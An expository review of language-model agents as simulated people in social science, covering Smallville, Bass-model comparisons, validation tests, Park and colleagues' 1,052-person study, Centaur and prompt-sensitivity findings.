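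1. It stores the event as a sentence in John's "memory stream", a list of everything he has perceived.
2. It gives each of John's memories a score and retrieves the highest-scoring ones.
3. It has the language model summarize them: Eddy is John's son, is composing music for a class, and likes to walk while he thinks about it.
4. It gives the model a description of John, the time, the event and this summary, and asks whether John should react, and how. The output suggests asking Eddy about the composition.
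5. It has the model rewrite John's plan for the rest of the day and generate the conversation, one line at a time.

The score in the second step is a simple sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gave the event when it happened (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking someone on a date). Relevance measures how similar the memory is to the current situation. The software rescales all three to a range of 0 to 1 before adding them.

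The model's answer about whether John should react is the closest thing to a decision here. But that answer depends on which memories the software retrieved, and the researchers chose the formula for retrieving them. If they had weighted recency differently, the model might have had John walk past his son.

When the importance ratings of recent events add up to 150, the model writes general conclusions, called reflections, which the software stores as memories. Without reflections, a character named Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, the neighbour he ran into most often, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

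The model also writes a plan each morning, first in outline and then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When Park and colleagues asked the model what Klaus should do at each moment without a plan, he had lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. Each lunch was a sensible continuation of the prompt. In Bratman's terms, the plan has some of the functions of an intention, because it settles when Klaus has lunch and guides what he does later.

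The language model also generates part of the simulated world. If a character makes an espresso, the software prompts the model to describe what happens to the coffee machine.

In Smallville's best-known episode, Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. After two days, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it, and five of the 12 who had heard about it from others turned up. Of the seven who stayed away, three told the researchers they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. Like any explanation a model writes afterwards, these answers may not give the real reason. Park and colleagues compare the characters to those in Disney films and say that the Smallville characters' behaviour does not imply "genuine agency".

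### Buying an electric bicycle in two models

In 1969, Frank Bass published a model of how new products spread. Each year, someone who hasn't bought the product does so with probability

$$p + qF$$

where $F$ is the share of people who already own it, $p$ is the influence of advertising and other outside sources, and $q$ is the influence of other owners. Suppose the product is an electric bicycle, $p$ is 0.03, $q$ is 0.38 and a fifth of people own one. A nurse who doesn't then buys one this year with probability $0.03 + 0.38 \times 0.2 = 0.106$. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she buys if it is below 0.106. (The version in Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, draws separate numbers for advertising and neighbours, which makes it 0.104.)

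If nobody owns an electric bicycle at the start, 3% of people buy one in the first year. Sales then rise until the eighth year, when 11% buy one, and by the end of that year 59% own one. A researcher can find out what word of mouth contributes by setting $q$ to zero and running the program again. Sales now fall every year, and only 22% own an electric bicycle after eight years.

In a language-model version, the prompt might describe a 34-year-old nurse with one child and ten neighbours, two of whom own an electric bicycle. One of the two says the bicycle has replaced her second car, while the other complains about the battery. The model might write that the nurse could save on parking at the hospital but is worried about the battery, so she will wait another year.

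Here too, a random draw can determine the outcome, because the software samples each token. But the probability comes from billions of weights applied to a page of text, whereas the Bass model uses a formula with two numbers that each have a meaning. A researcher can estimate the language model's probability by running the same prompt 1,000 times, which would typically give a figure within about one percentage point of the true one. But that figure is for one nurse with one set of neighbours, and any change to the text may change it.

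| | Bass model | Language-model version |
|---|---|---|
| **What a researcher can inspect** | The whole rule | The prompt and the output, but no readable rule |
| **What a researcher can vary** | $p$, $q$ and who knows whom | The persona, memories, wording and model |
| **What could explain faster sales** | A higher $p$ or $q$ | Any of these, or several together |

### Five dilemmas

Zeng and colleagues imagine building the second kind of model with 100 characters, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. The researchers run into five dilemmas.

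The first is that a step in the Bass model usually represents a year, while a conversation takes minutes. The researcher must either treat one chat between Novy and Stony as a year of changing opinions or simulate thousands of chats, most of them trivial.

A second question is how far the researcher should interfere. Real neighbours talk about the weather, which adds nothing to a model of bicycle sales. But if the researcher tells the characters to discuss only the bicycle and decide within ten rounds, the decision is partly staged. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a simulated street in which households could move away. When households could take as many or as few actions as the situation called for, they mostly chatted and followed their routines, and a household decided to move in only one of six runs. When each household had to pick one action per period, households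 decided to move in all six.

The third dilemma is whether to fall back on rules. A researcher could tell Stony to buy after seeing six advertisements, but then the conversations serve no purpose. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) shows how a language model can add little when rules handle the rest of a simulation. It used a language model in Schelling's model only for one agent's judgement of which neighbours were similar. The dynamics didn't change, but the program became much slower.

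The fourth is that characters should stay in role but also develop. Stony shouldn't buy a bicycle just because Novy mentions a wonderful ride together that never happened, but he also shouldn't keep refusing for thirty years while everyone around him changes their mind. Something like the first problem happened in Smallville, where other characters kept suggesting ideas for the party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and Isabella rarely said no. Eventually she said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that training on instructions had made the characters too cooperative.

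The fifth dilemma is how to interpret the result. The researcher ends up with a sales curve and a huge number of conversations. If the curve rises too quickly, the researcher has no $q$ to lower, and rewriting the prompts may change several things at once.

Zeng and colleagues didn't build the model, and some of these problems also occur in other kinds of models. The Bass model also compresses a year of conversations into the number $q$, and nobody can say exactly how. But $q$ is obviously a simplification, whereas a transcript of Novy talking to Stony looks like a real conversation. The fifth dilemma is the most serious for anyone who wants an explanation, and it is the one researchers have since tested.

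### Using a sentence as a parameter

Liu and colleagues tried to add the controls that Zeng and colleagues say such simulations lack. They ran each simulation twice with the same model, characters and starting conditions, but in one run they added a sentence to every character's description. They repeated the comparison with different models and wordings.

The simulated street had 32 homes, and 30% of the households were Black at the start. In the runs without an added sentence, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households left in each half-year, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Adding "Your family would rather not live beside families unlike yourselves", or a variant of it, widened the gap by 4.3 points on average. Adding a sentence about wanting one's children to grow up among different kinds of people narrowed it by 1.7 points.

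Across four simulated worlds, they tested 23 such rules, and 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction. If the sentences did nothing, we would expect about one such effect. So researchers can run controlled experiments on simulated people, and Zeng and colleagues were too pessimistic about this.

A sentence is still a much less reliable control than $q$. In a game where players could contribute money to a shared project, some ways of expressing a dislike of inequality raised contributions and others lowered them. Moving a sentence within the description could also change its effect.

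Sometimes a written rule didn't produce the behaviour it described. One rule was that the family thinks better of new neighbours after getting to know them, which should encourage contact. Instead, the share of actions directed at neighbours fell from 43% to 34%.

In another simulated world, generosity was supposed to spread from person to person as players changed partners. Some of the sentences did change contributions, but the change could appear in the first round, before anyone had seen what a partner did. A researcher who looked only at the totals might have attributed the change to the spread of generosity, even though contributions could change without it.

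### Judging a decision by its prose

Many researchers ask people whether the characters seem believable, rather than running such experiments. Zhao and colleagues cite a review in which 22 of 35 papers on language-model simulations used believability as their main test.

In Smallville, a language model runs the characters in a simulated town. Park and colleagues had 100 people watch a replay of a character's life and rank several sets of interview answers by how believable they were. The full system's answers ranked above those from versions without reflections, plans or memories, and above those of human workers who had watched the replay and written in the character's voice. This is good evidence that memory and planning make the characters more convincing. But since the software's answers ranked above ones people wrote, the test measures something other than how closely the software resembles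 a person.

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that many different hidden decision rules can produce equally plausible text. The nurse's worry about the battery would fit a rule that she waits until three neighbours own a bicycle, or a rule that she agrees with whoever spoke last. Both rules make her wait this year, but they predict different behaviour next year.

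In the October 2026 version of their paper, Taillandier and colleagues propose a way to measure the fluency fallacy, in which good prose hides the difference between valid and invalid decisions. Evaluators give each decision a plausibility score, and the researcher separately establishes which decisions were valid. The measure is

$$FF = 1 - \text{AUC}$$

where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid decision has a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen invalid one. Suppose two valid decisions score 0.9 and 0.6, and two invalid ones score 0.8 and 0.7. There are four ways to pair a valid decision with an invalid one. The valid decision wins both pairs that include the 0.9 and loses both that include the 0.6, so the AUC is 2/4 and $FF$ is 0.5. These evaluators might as well have guessed. Perfect evaluators would get an $FF$ of 0, and a value above 0.5 would mean that the invalid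 decisions tended to look better.

A simpler measure would be the average plausibility of invalid decisions, but that would also be high for evaluators who give everything a high score. Adding 0.1 to all four scores leaves the AUC unchanged.

The measure has a weakness, because evaluators could also do badly if the decisions are hard to judge. To attribute poor results to the prose, a researcher would need to show one group the decisions with their justifications and another group only the logs of what the characters did. If the second group had a clearly lower $FF$, the prose would be the likely cause.

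It may also be hard to establish which decisions are valid. Taillandier and colleagues cite preliminary tests in which characters kept up a plausible conversation while making false claims about what they owned. A program could catch those claims, or a character spending money she didn't have, by checking a ledger, but that wouldn't show whether a nurse would really wait another year for a bicycle. For decisions like the nurse's, they suggest changing something that should matter, such as the price, and checking whether the choice changes in the right direction. They haven't used this measure themselves, so nobody knows yet how large the fallacy is in practice.

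### The right pattern from the wrong cause

Even if a simulation passes a harder test and its sales curve matches the real one, this doesn't confirm that the simulated people buy bicycles for the same reasons as real people. Modellers have long known that different rules for individuals can produce the same collective pattern.

In the simulated street, Liu and colleagues tested four rules that they expected to widen the gap between white and Black departures, including a dislike of being in the minority and an expectation that similar neighbours would soon leave. All four did. A researcher who knew only that the gap had grown couldn't tell which rule had caused it. Timing could help, because households that expected others to leave moved earlier, on average in period 7 of 20 rather than period 11. For this reason, modellers often require a model to match several patterns at once.

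Taillandier and colleagues think that language models make the problem worse. In an ordinary agent-based model, the competing explanations are rules that anyone can read and eliminate one by one, but a language model's rule is hidden in its weights.

They propose a null-model test of whether the language model contributes anything to the pattern. The researcher keeps the rest of the simulation the same but replaces each character with a dummy that ignores everyone else and chooses at random, with the same overall frequencies as the original characters. If the collective pattern stays the same, the characters' conversations and deliberations weren't needed to produce it.

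The Bass model is a useful trial case because we know that its buyers influence each other. Over the first eight years, about 9.1% of all the yearly decisions are decisions to buy. If dummies had a fixed 9.1% chance of buying, their sales would fall from 9.1% in the first year to 4.7% in the eighth, while sales in the Bass model rise from 3% to 11%. The test would therefore correctly detect that the model's buyers don't act on fixed probabilities alone. If a language-model simulation produced the same falling curve as its dummies, the talk between neighbours would have made no difference to sales.

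Taillandier and colleagues want researchers to choose in advance how big a difference between the two curves would matter, say two percentage points. The researchers must then use two separate tests to show that the dummies' result is neither that much higher nor that much lower. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a large difference might go undetected in a few noisy runs.

Passing the test would still prove little about deliberation, because the dummies ignore their neighbours, and a character that only copied its neighbours would also beat them. Taillandier and colleagues therefore propose a second comparison, with a simple rule fitted to the same human data, such as buying once enough neighbours have bought. The language model has to match the real pattern better than this rule does, by a margin set in advance.

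In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) ran related tests on EconAgent, a simulated economy in which a language model decides each month whether a household works and how much it spends. EconAgent had reproduced Okun's law, in which output falls as unemployment rises, and the Phillips curve, in which inflation tends to be lower when unemployment is higher.

Itkin replaced the households' decision to work in EconAgent with a coin toss and still got Okun's law, with a correlation of −0.998. Output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many people work, so the law holds whatever the households do. Reproducing the law was therefore not evidence that the households behaved like people.

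The Phillips curve did depend on behaviour, mainly on whether households worked more when prices rose. Itkin collected several thousand decisions from a DeepSeek model, fitted a formula with twelve parameters to them and ran the simulated economy with the formula in place of the model. The correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.43 when the formula was fitted to decisions generated without written reasoning, and −0.73 when it was fitted to decisions generated after written reasoning. In the original simulation, the correlation was −0.62.

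This result doesn't fully support either side. Asking for written reasoning changed the whole economy, so the reasoning must have had some effect. But once the researcher had the decisions, a short formula could replace the language model and still produce the curve. Simple replacements like this work best when everyone reacts to the same signal, such as the inflation rate. Itkin found that they can fail when people react mainly to their neighbours, as bicycle buyers might.

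### When the right behaviour is enough

People who defend these simulations can reply that the characters don't need to think. Zhao and colleagues point out that a barometer helps predict rain without causing it. Similarly, a bicycle company forecasting next year's sales may not care why the nurse buys a bicycle.

The nurse in the Bass model doesn't deliberate either. A random number and a threshold determine what she does, and social scientists have used agents like her for decades. If language models couldn't stand in for people because they don't deliberate, neither could the agents in the Bass model or Schelling's households. I think this defeats the simple version of the critics' argument, that a language model can't stand in for a person because it only predicts tokens.

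But nobody mistakes the Bass model's formula for the nurse's thoughts, and its assumptions are few enough to state and test. When a language-model simulation is meant to explain a pattern, Zhao and colleagues similarly ask the researcher to say which parts of it stand for which real causes, and then to look for evidence that could prove this wrong. If simulated users of a social network become polarized, for example, the cause might be their prompts, the network or the feed that selects what they see. Switching off the feed's preference for popular posts would help to separate these possible causes.

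A researcher can explain how purchases spread without understanding the network's weights by treating each simulated buyer as a black box, just as an explanation of traffic jams can leave out the drivers' brains. But such an explanation can't show why the nurse buys, and the reasons in her transcript don't show it either.

The black box still has to respond correctly to whatever the researcher changes. Suppose the simulation matches past bicycle sales, and a city wants to know how a €300 subsidy would change them. A language model that had learned the usual sales curve from its training text could reproduce past sales and still get the subsidy's effect wrong. "The right behaviour" therefore has to include what people would do in situations that haven't happened yet, and a researcher can test this only by comparing simulated people with real people whose circumstances have changed.

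## How simulated people compare with real ones

The most direct way to test a simulated person is to model it on a real one and compare their answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. The group roughly matched the country in age, gender, race, region, education and party loyalty. Several of the researchers had also worked on Smallville.

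### A thousand people and their simulations

An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours on their life and views on society. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

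To simulate a participant, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about that person and told it to answer as the participant would. The information never included the participant's answer to the question being tested.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
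| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic facts to predict people's answers worked barely better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. This is a problem for the many simulations that rely on prompts like "you are a 34-year-old nurse with one child".

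An earlier version of the study became known for a more impressive number. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites it as showing that interview-based agents reached 85% of the participants' own consistency. If we divide the new interview score by the retest score in the same way, we get 87%. But giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on this measure, without using any information about the individual. A better question is how much of the distance between that crude guess and the retest the simulations covered:

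$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 0.67$$

The figure for the interview alone is 0.5. That is still an achievement, because the interviews contained direct answers to only about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

A standard statistical method with no language model did about as well as the best simulations, with 72.6%, using demographics and other survey answers. But it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question, so it couldn't predict answers to a question nobody had been asked yet.

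The simulations did much worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined interview and survey simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. In one of the games, the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has no say. The first player earns the most by keeping everything, but many people share. Across the games, the simulated people's choices were closer to the most profitable ones than real people's were, and the interviews didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money is at stake. If so, a simulation might predict the nurse's opinion of electric bicycles quite well and still be wrong about whether she buys one.

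### Training a model on human choices

Another approach is to train the model on what people did in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the next token in these texts, counting only the tokens that recorded a human choice toward the loss.

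The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The resulting model, Centaur, had an average loss of 0.44 on these people's choices, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made ($e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64$), while Llama gave 56% and the specialized models gave 57%. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

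Centaur also did well on experiments it hadn't seen. Its training data included a learning task about spaceships that visit planets to find treasure, and it predicted choices in a version about magic carpets better than a specialized model did. It could also handle a task with three options, although the most similar tasks in training had two. When it generated whole sequences of choices by itself, they varied roughly as people's do.

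These results persuaded Binz and colleagues to call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) counters that Centaur is on the way to being a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. The paper predicts that the same method would work for almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not a human produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't can get the same score if we compare only their outputs.

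Binz and colleagues partly answer their critics by showing that Centaur's internal activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did, although Centaur was not trained on brain data. This is some evidence that Centaur resembles people in more than the choices it makes, but its activations could correlate with brain activity even if it and people make choices differently. The critics are right about explanation, but forecasting new experiments only requires Centaur's predictions to be correct.

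### A game that models played differently

In at least one new experiment, simulated people did not behave like real ones. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) used a simple game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra.

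Someone who doesn't think about the other player will probably ask for 20. A player who expects this can ask for 19 and receive 39. A player who expects 19 can ask for 18 and receive 38, and so on. The request suggests how many steps ahead a player has thought. In the original experiment, with 108 people, the typical request was 17, which is three steps.

Gao and colleagues had eight models play the game 1,000 times each in early 2024. Every advanced model except GPT-3.5 asked for 19 or 20, and GPT-3.5's requests were more scattered than people's. All eight models' distributions of requests differed significantly from the human one. Telling the models to think step by step mostly didn't help. The results also changed with the language of the prompt, and GPT-4's requests reflected fewer steps of thinking ahead in Chinese than in English. Centaur didn't reproduce the human pattern either. Only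 a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on human results did, and they believe it was just copying those results.

The eight models are now very old. Current ones can think three steps ahead, but that wouldn't necessarily make them play like people. In the study by Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, which is far more capable than any of the eight, made choices that were too rational rather than too simple. To match 108 people, a model has to think only as many steps ahead as each of them did, and that number may vary from person to person.

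### Too little variety

A simulation can get the average answer right and still make people too similar to one another. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations given only demographic facts produced answers with a standard deviation 70% as large as the participants', which is about half the variance. Adding the interview and survey answers raised the standard deviation to 87% of the participants'.

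The simulated people were also too predictable. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants and 0.57 in the demographic simulations, so simulated conservatives held the expected conservative view much more consistently than real ones. The answers from these simulations matched those of the person they represented only 61% of the time, but matched those of a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time.

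Taillandier and colleagues report that this flattening is worse for some groups than others. Models tend to preserve more variety among well-documented groups, such as educated Western city-dwellers, while simulated rural or non-Western people are more likely to express the model's default views. Stronger prompts don't reliably fix this, because they can turn a character into a caricature.

The later stages of training may partly explain the reduced variety because, unlike pretraining, they don't reward a model for matching how common each answer is. Taillandier and colleagues cite evidence that this later training reduces variety. But the effect varies between models, since Park and colleagues found little loss of variance in the older GPT-4o.

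The usual way of scoring simulations can favor those with too little variety. Suppose 60% of real nurses answer yes to a question. A simulation in which every nurse says yes is right about 60% of them. One in which a random 60% say yes preserves the variety, but is right about only 52% on average ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Park and colleagues found something similar when they trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' choices in the economic games. It had a lower average error than any of the prompted simulations, but it achieved this by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

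In an agent-based model, the loss of variety can change the collective result. Suppose 100 people each buy an electric bicycle once enough others have bought one. The first person needs no other buyers, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up buying. If a simulation gives all of them the average requirement, 49.5, nobody buys.

Low variety also makes experimental effects look larger, because researchers usually divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, demographic simulations typically overstated the effect by a factor of 8.2, and the best prompted simulations by a factor of 4.9. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who used the best prompted simulations to plan a study could recruit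 about one twenty-fourth of the people it needed. The simulations got the relative sizes of the effects largely right, with a correlation of 0.92, but across only five experiments.

### Results the model may have read about

When simulated people behave like real ones, the model may be repeating published results. Gao and colleagues tested for this by asking models to recite the instructions of various games. The models recited them almost perfectly for the classic games, on which earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people. They couldn't recite the instructions for the less famous 11–20 game, and they did badly on it. This suggests that some of the earlier successes came from memory, although a model might know a game's results without being able to recite its rules.

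The most detailed dispute about this concerns social conventions. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes an experiment in which a program repeatedly paired copies of a model at random. In one version, each copy chose one of two letters. If the letters matched, both copies gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each prompt included a record of earlier rounds but didn't mention a wider group. The whole population still settled on one letter.

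Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that this doesn't show a convention emerging spontaneously. The software was written to make a choice more likely after it led to a match, and the models may already have learned from their training data how such games end. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. The results would therefore look the same whether the copies were coordinating as people do or reproducing descriptions of people from their training data.

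Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their experiment in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and every model's answer was always one opponent. Players who believed this and stuck with their first successful letter would prevent a consensus, because different pairs would settle on different letters.

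They also point to results that a memorized ending wouldn't explain. A small group of copies that always chose the other letter could overturn an established convention. Populations also had unexplained preferences, even when single copies had shown none. When the options were X and Y, all 40 populations settled on X. With F and J, 24 of 40 settled on F, which could easily be chance. Some populations of Llama-3.1-70B switched from their convention to a more strongly preferred one without such a minority.

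The success of the stubborn minorities is the weakest of these arguments, because earlier experiments with people had found the same thing, and those findings could have been in the model's training data. The favourites and the spontaneous switches are much harder to attribute to memory, and they show that interaction between the copies produced something no single copy had planned. But Flint Ashery and colleagues think the favourites may be specific to language models, so the results least likely to come from published studies are also the least useful as evidence about people.

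A researcher could avoid the problem by using a completely new game, but there would be no human results to compare with until somebody ran the experiment on people. Barrie and Törnberg note that people can have this problem too, since economics students, who have learned the theory, reach the predicted outcome in coordination games more often than others do.

### Results that depend on the wording

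Details in the prompt that the researcher considers irrelevant can also change a simulation's results. This is hard to measure without knowing the right result, so Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared language models with a mathematical model whose correct output they could calculate.

In this model, each person's opinion is a number between −1 and 1. At every step, people adopt the average opinion of their neighbours, but ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own:

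$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|} \sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t)$$

Here $N_i(t)$ is the set of neighbours whose opinions differ from person $i$'s by at most $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.9 and the nurse's opinion is 0.2, while her neighbours are at 0.5, 0.8 and −0.9. She ignores the neighbour at −0.9, and her new opinion is 0.65.

In the language-model version, the numbers became posts about whether a free market is better than a planned economy. The model read the neighbours' posts and wrote an updated opinion, which another prompt converted back into a number. The original conversion prompt asked whether a post's position was 1, with −1 as the alternative. With this prompt and 20 simulated people who were all connected, Llama-2 put 11.8% of opinions on the wrong side of the debate. The error rose to 44.0% when Ju and colleagues asked whether the position was 1 or −1, and to 49.3% when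 they asked for a score from −5 to 5. Removing line breaks and apostrophes reduced Llama-3's average error on an 11-point scale from 2.1 to 1.2.

The first rewording had a much smaller effect in some other settings. In one, the figure rose only from 15.5% to 18.4%. Both rewordings changed only how the model converted opinions into numbers, not how the simulated people formed those opinions. So Ju and colleagues showed that the measurement was unreliable, but not necessarily that the simulated people were unstable. This is still a problem for researchers, because the numbers are their results.

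These models are old, and newer ones are probably less affected by line breaks, though sentence position still affected the results in Liu and colleagues' 2026 simulations. The test also measures only whether the simulation follows its instructions. A perfect score would mean that the simulated people behave like a simple formula, which real people often don't do.

### How researchers check their simulations

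Park and colleagues' simulated people answered questions individually and did not interact. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed only simulations in which agents interact, so it excluded the project. Larooij and Törnberg found 35 such papers and examined how the results in each had been checked.

About half of the studies used some objective comparison with the outside world. Subjective judgement was the main check in 22, the figure that Zhao and colleagues cite, and the only check in 15. Subjective checks included asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable, and noting that the result resembled a familiar social pattern. Familiar patterns are the ones most likely to appear in a model's training text.

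Larooij and Törnberg also found that many checks had little to do with the purpose of the simulation. A researcher studying how a feed affects a social network learns little from whether the simulated posts sound human, and should compare what simulated and real users share and whom they follow. Larooij and Törnberg ask for at least a test of the outcome or mechanism the simulation is about, evidence from real people, and results from more than one run. One person classified all the papers, so the counts could be slightly off, but the overall picture is unlikely to change.

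Better tests wouldn't necessarily end the use of simulated people. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) argues that they can't replace human participants but recommends them as a supplement. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) suggests using them to find badly worded survey questions before the survey goes out, or to decide which groups to interview in greater numbers. Mistakes in these uses do little harm, because real people answer the survey afterwards. Madden also cites a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of many experimental effects, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so memorized results can't fully explain its accuracy.

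### Repeating a prompt is not polling people

A researcher can cheaply generate 10,000 simulated tenants. Suppose 70% of them say they would support a rent cap. With a random sample of 10,000 real tenants, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points. With simulated tenants, that margin applies only to the share the model would produce if the researcher kept generating responses. If 55% of real tenants support the cap, the simulation is wrong by 15 points, and generating a million more simulated tenants would not reduce that error.

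Madden warns more generally against reading a model's outputs as calibrated beliefs about a population. Someone with coherent beliefs about tenants, who has heard from 19 of them, should make the same prediction for the 20th as for the 200th, because the order is arbitrary. In symbols, for any $k \geq 1$:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

Here $Z_{1:n}$ are the answers so far. Madden cites tests by Falck and colleagues in which GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B broke this rule. As the models generated more answers and took them as input, their predictions drifted in a consistent direction, although those answers added no new information about the world. Models with more post-training generally did worse.

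The simple remedy for a survey is to use a fresh conversation for each simulated person. This isn't possible in an agent-based model, because the simulated people are supposed to hear what their neighbours say. The researcher then has to separate real influence between neighbours from drift that would have happened anyway. Madden recommends calculating the margin of error with methods that compare the model with human data and limit how many simulated answers count, so that the margin stays wider when the match is worse.

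### Ranking the uses

Taillandier and colleagues rank four uses of simulated people, starting with the one they consider safest:

| Use | Their verdict | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| **Games for teaching and training** | Very useful | Protection against false statements |
| **Exploring possible explanations** | Defensible under conditions | The same broad pattern with different random draws, wordings and models, and a prediction that others can test on people |
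| **Testing explanations** | Only as part of a simulation with explicit rules | Evidence at several levels, and a better explanation than a simple rule gives |
| **Precise forecasts**, such as election results | Unsupported | No set of conditions makes current general-purpose models reliable enough |

For testing explanations, Taillandier and colleagues describe a simulated farmer who must decide how much to irrigate during a drought. A language model scores three things from 0 to 1: the farmer's attitude to irrigating, what the neighbours seem to expect, and how much control the farmer feels they have. A formula then takes a weighted average of the scores. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, the result is 0.64, so the farmer tries to use 64% of the water the crop needs. A separate program checks whether that much water is available. Anyone can inspect the formula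 and change the weights. But Taillandier and colleagues warn of "physics washing", where an accurate model of the river makes an untested model of the farmer look scientific.

This ranking does not seem to depend on language models being unable to reason. Taillandier and colleagues say that the models reproduce patterns of language without representing the causes of human decisions, but they explain why precise forecasts are unsupported by citing sensitivity to prompts, random drift and skewed training data. A model could have all these faults and still reason well. Lin thinks that language models have no minds, but still recommends using them alongside human participants.

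Better reasoning could make a simulation worse. A model that worked out the most profitable move in every game would poorly simulate people who share their money. Using a model to test an explanation of human behavior requires that what happens inside the model resemble what happens in people, including their mistakes and habits.

Simulations also match people too poorly to make precise forecasts. In Park and colleagues' study, the best prompted simulations missed the average answer to a survey question by 0.16 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, this would be an error of 8 percentage points, which is far too large to forecast a close election.

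Training on human answers can reduce such errors, but the model still produces text by predicting the next token. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers, its accuracy on the survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, and most of the distortions shrank. The same approach didn't fix the economic games, where the simulated people went from too selfish to too generous.
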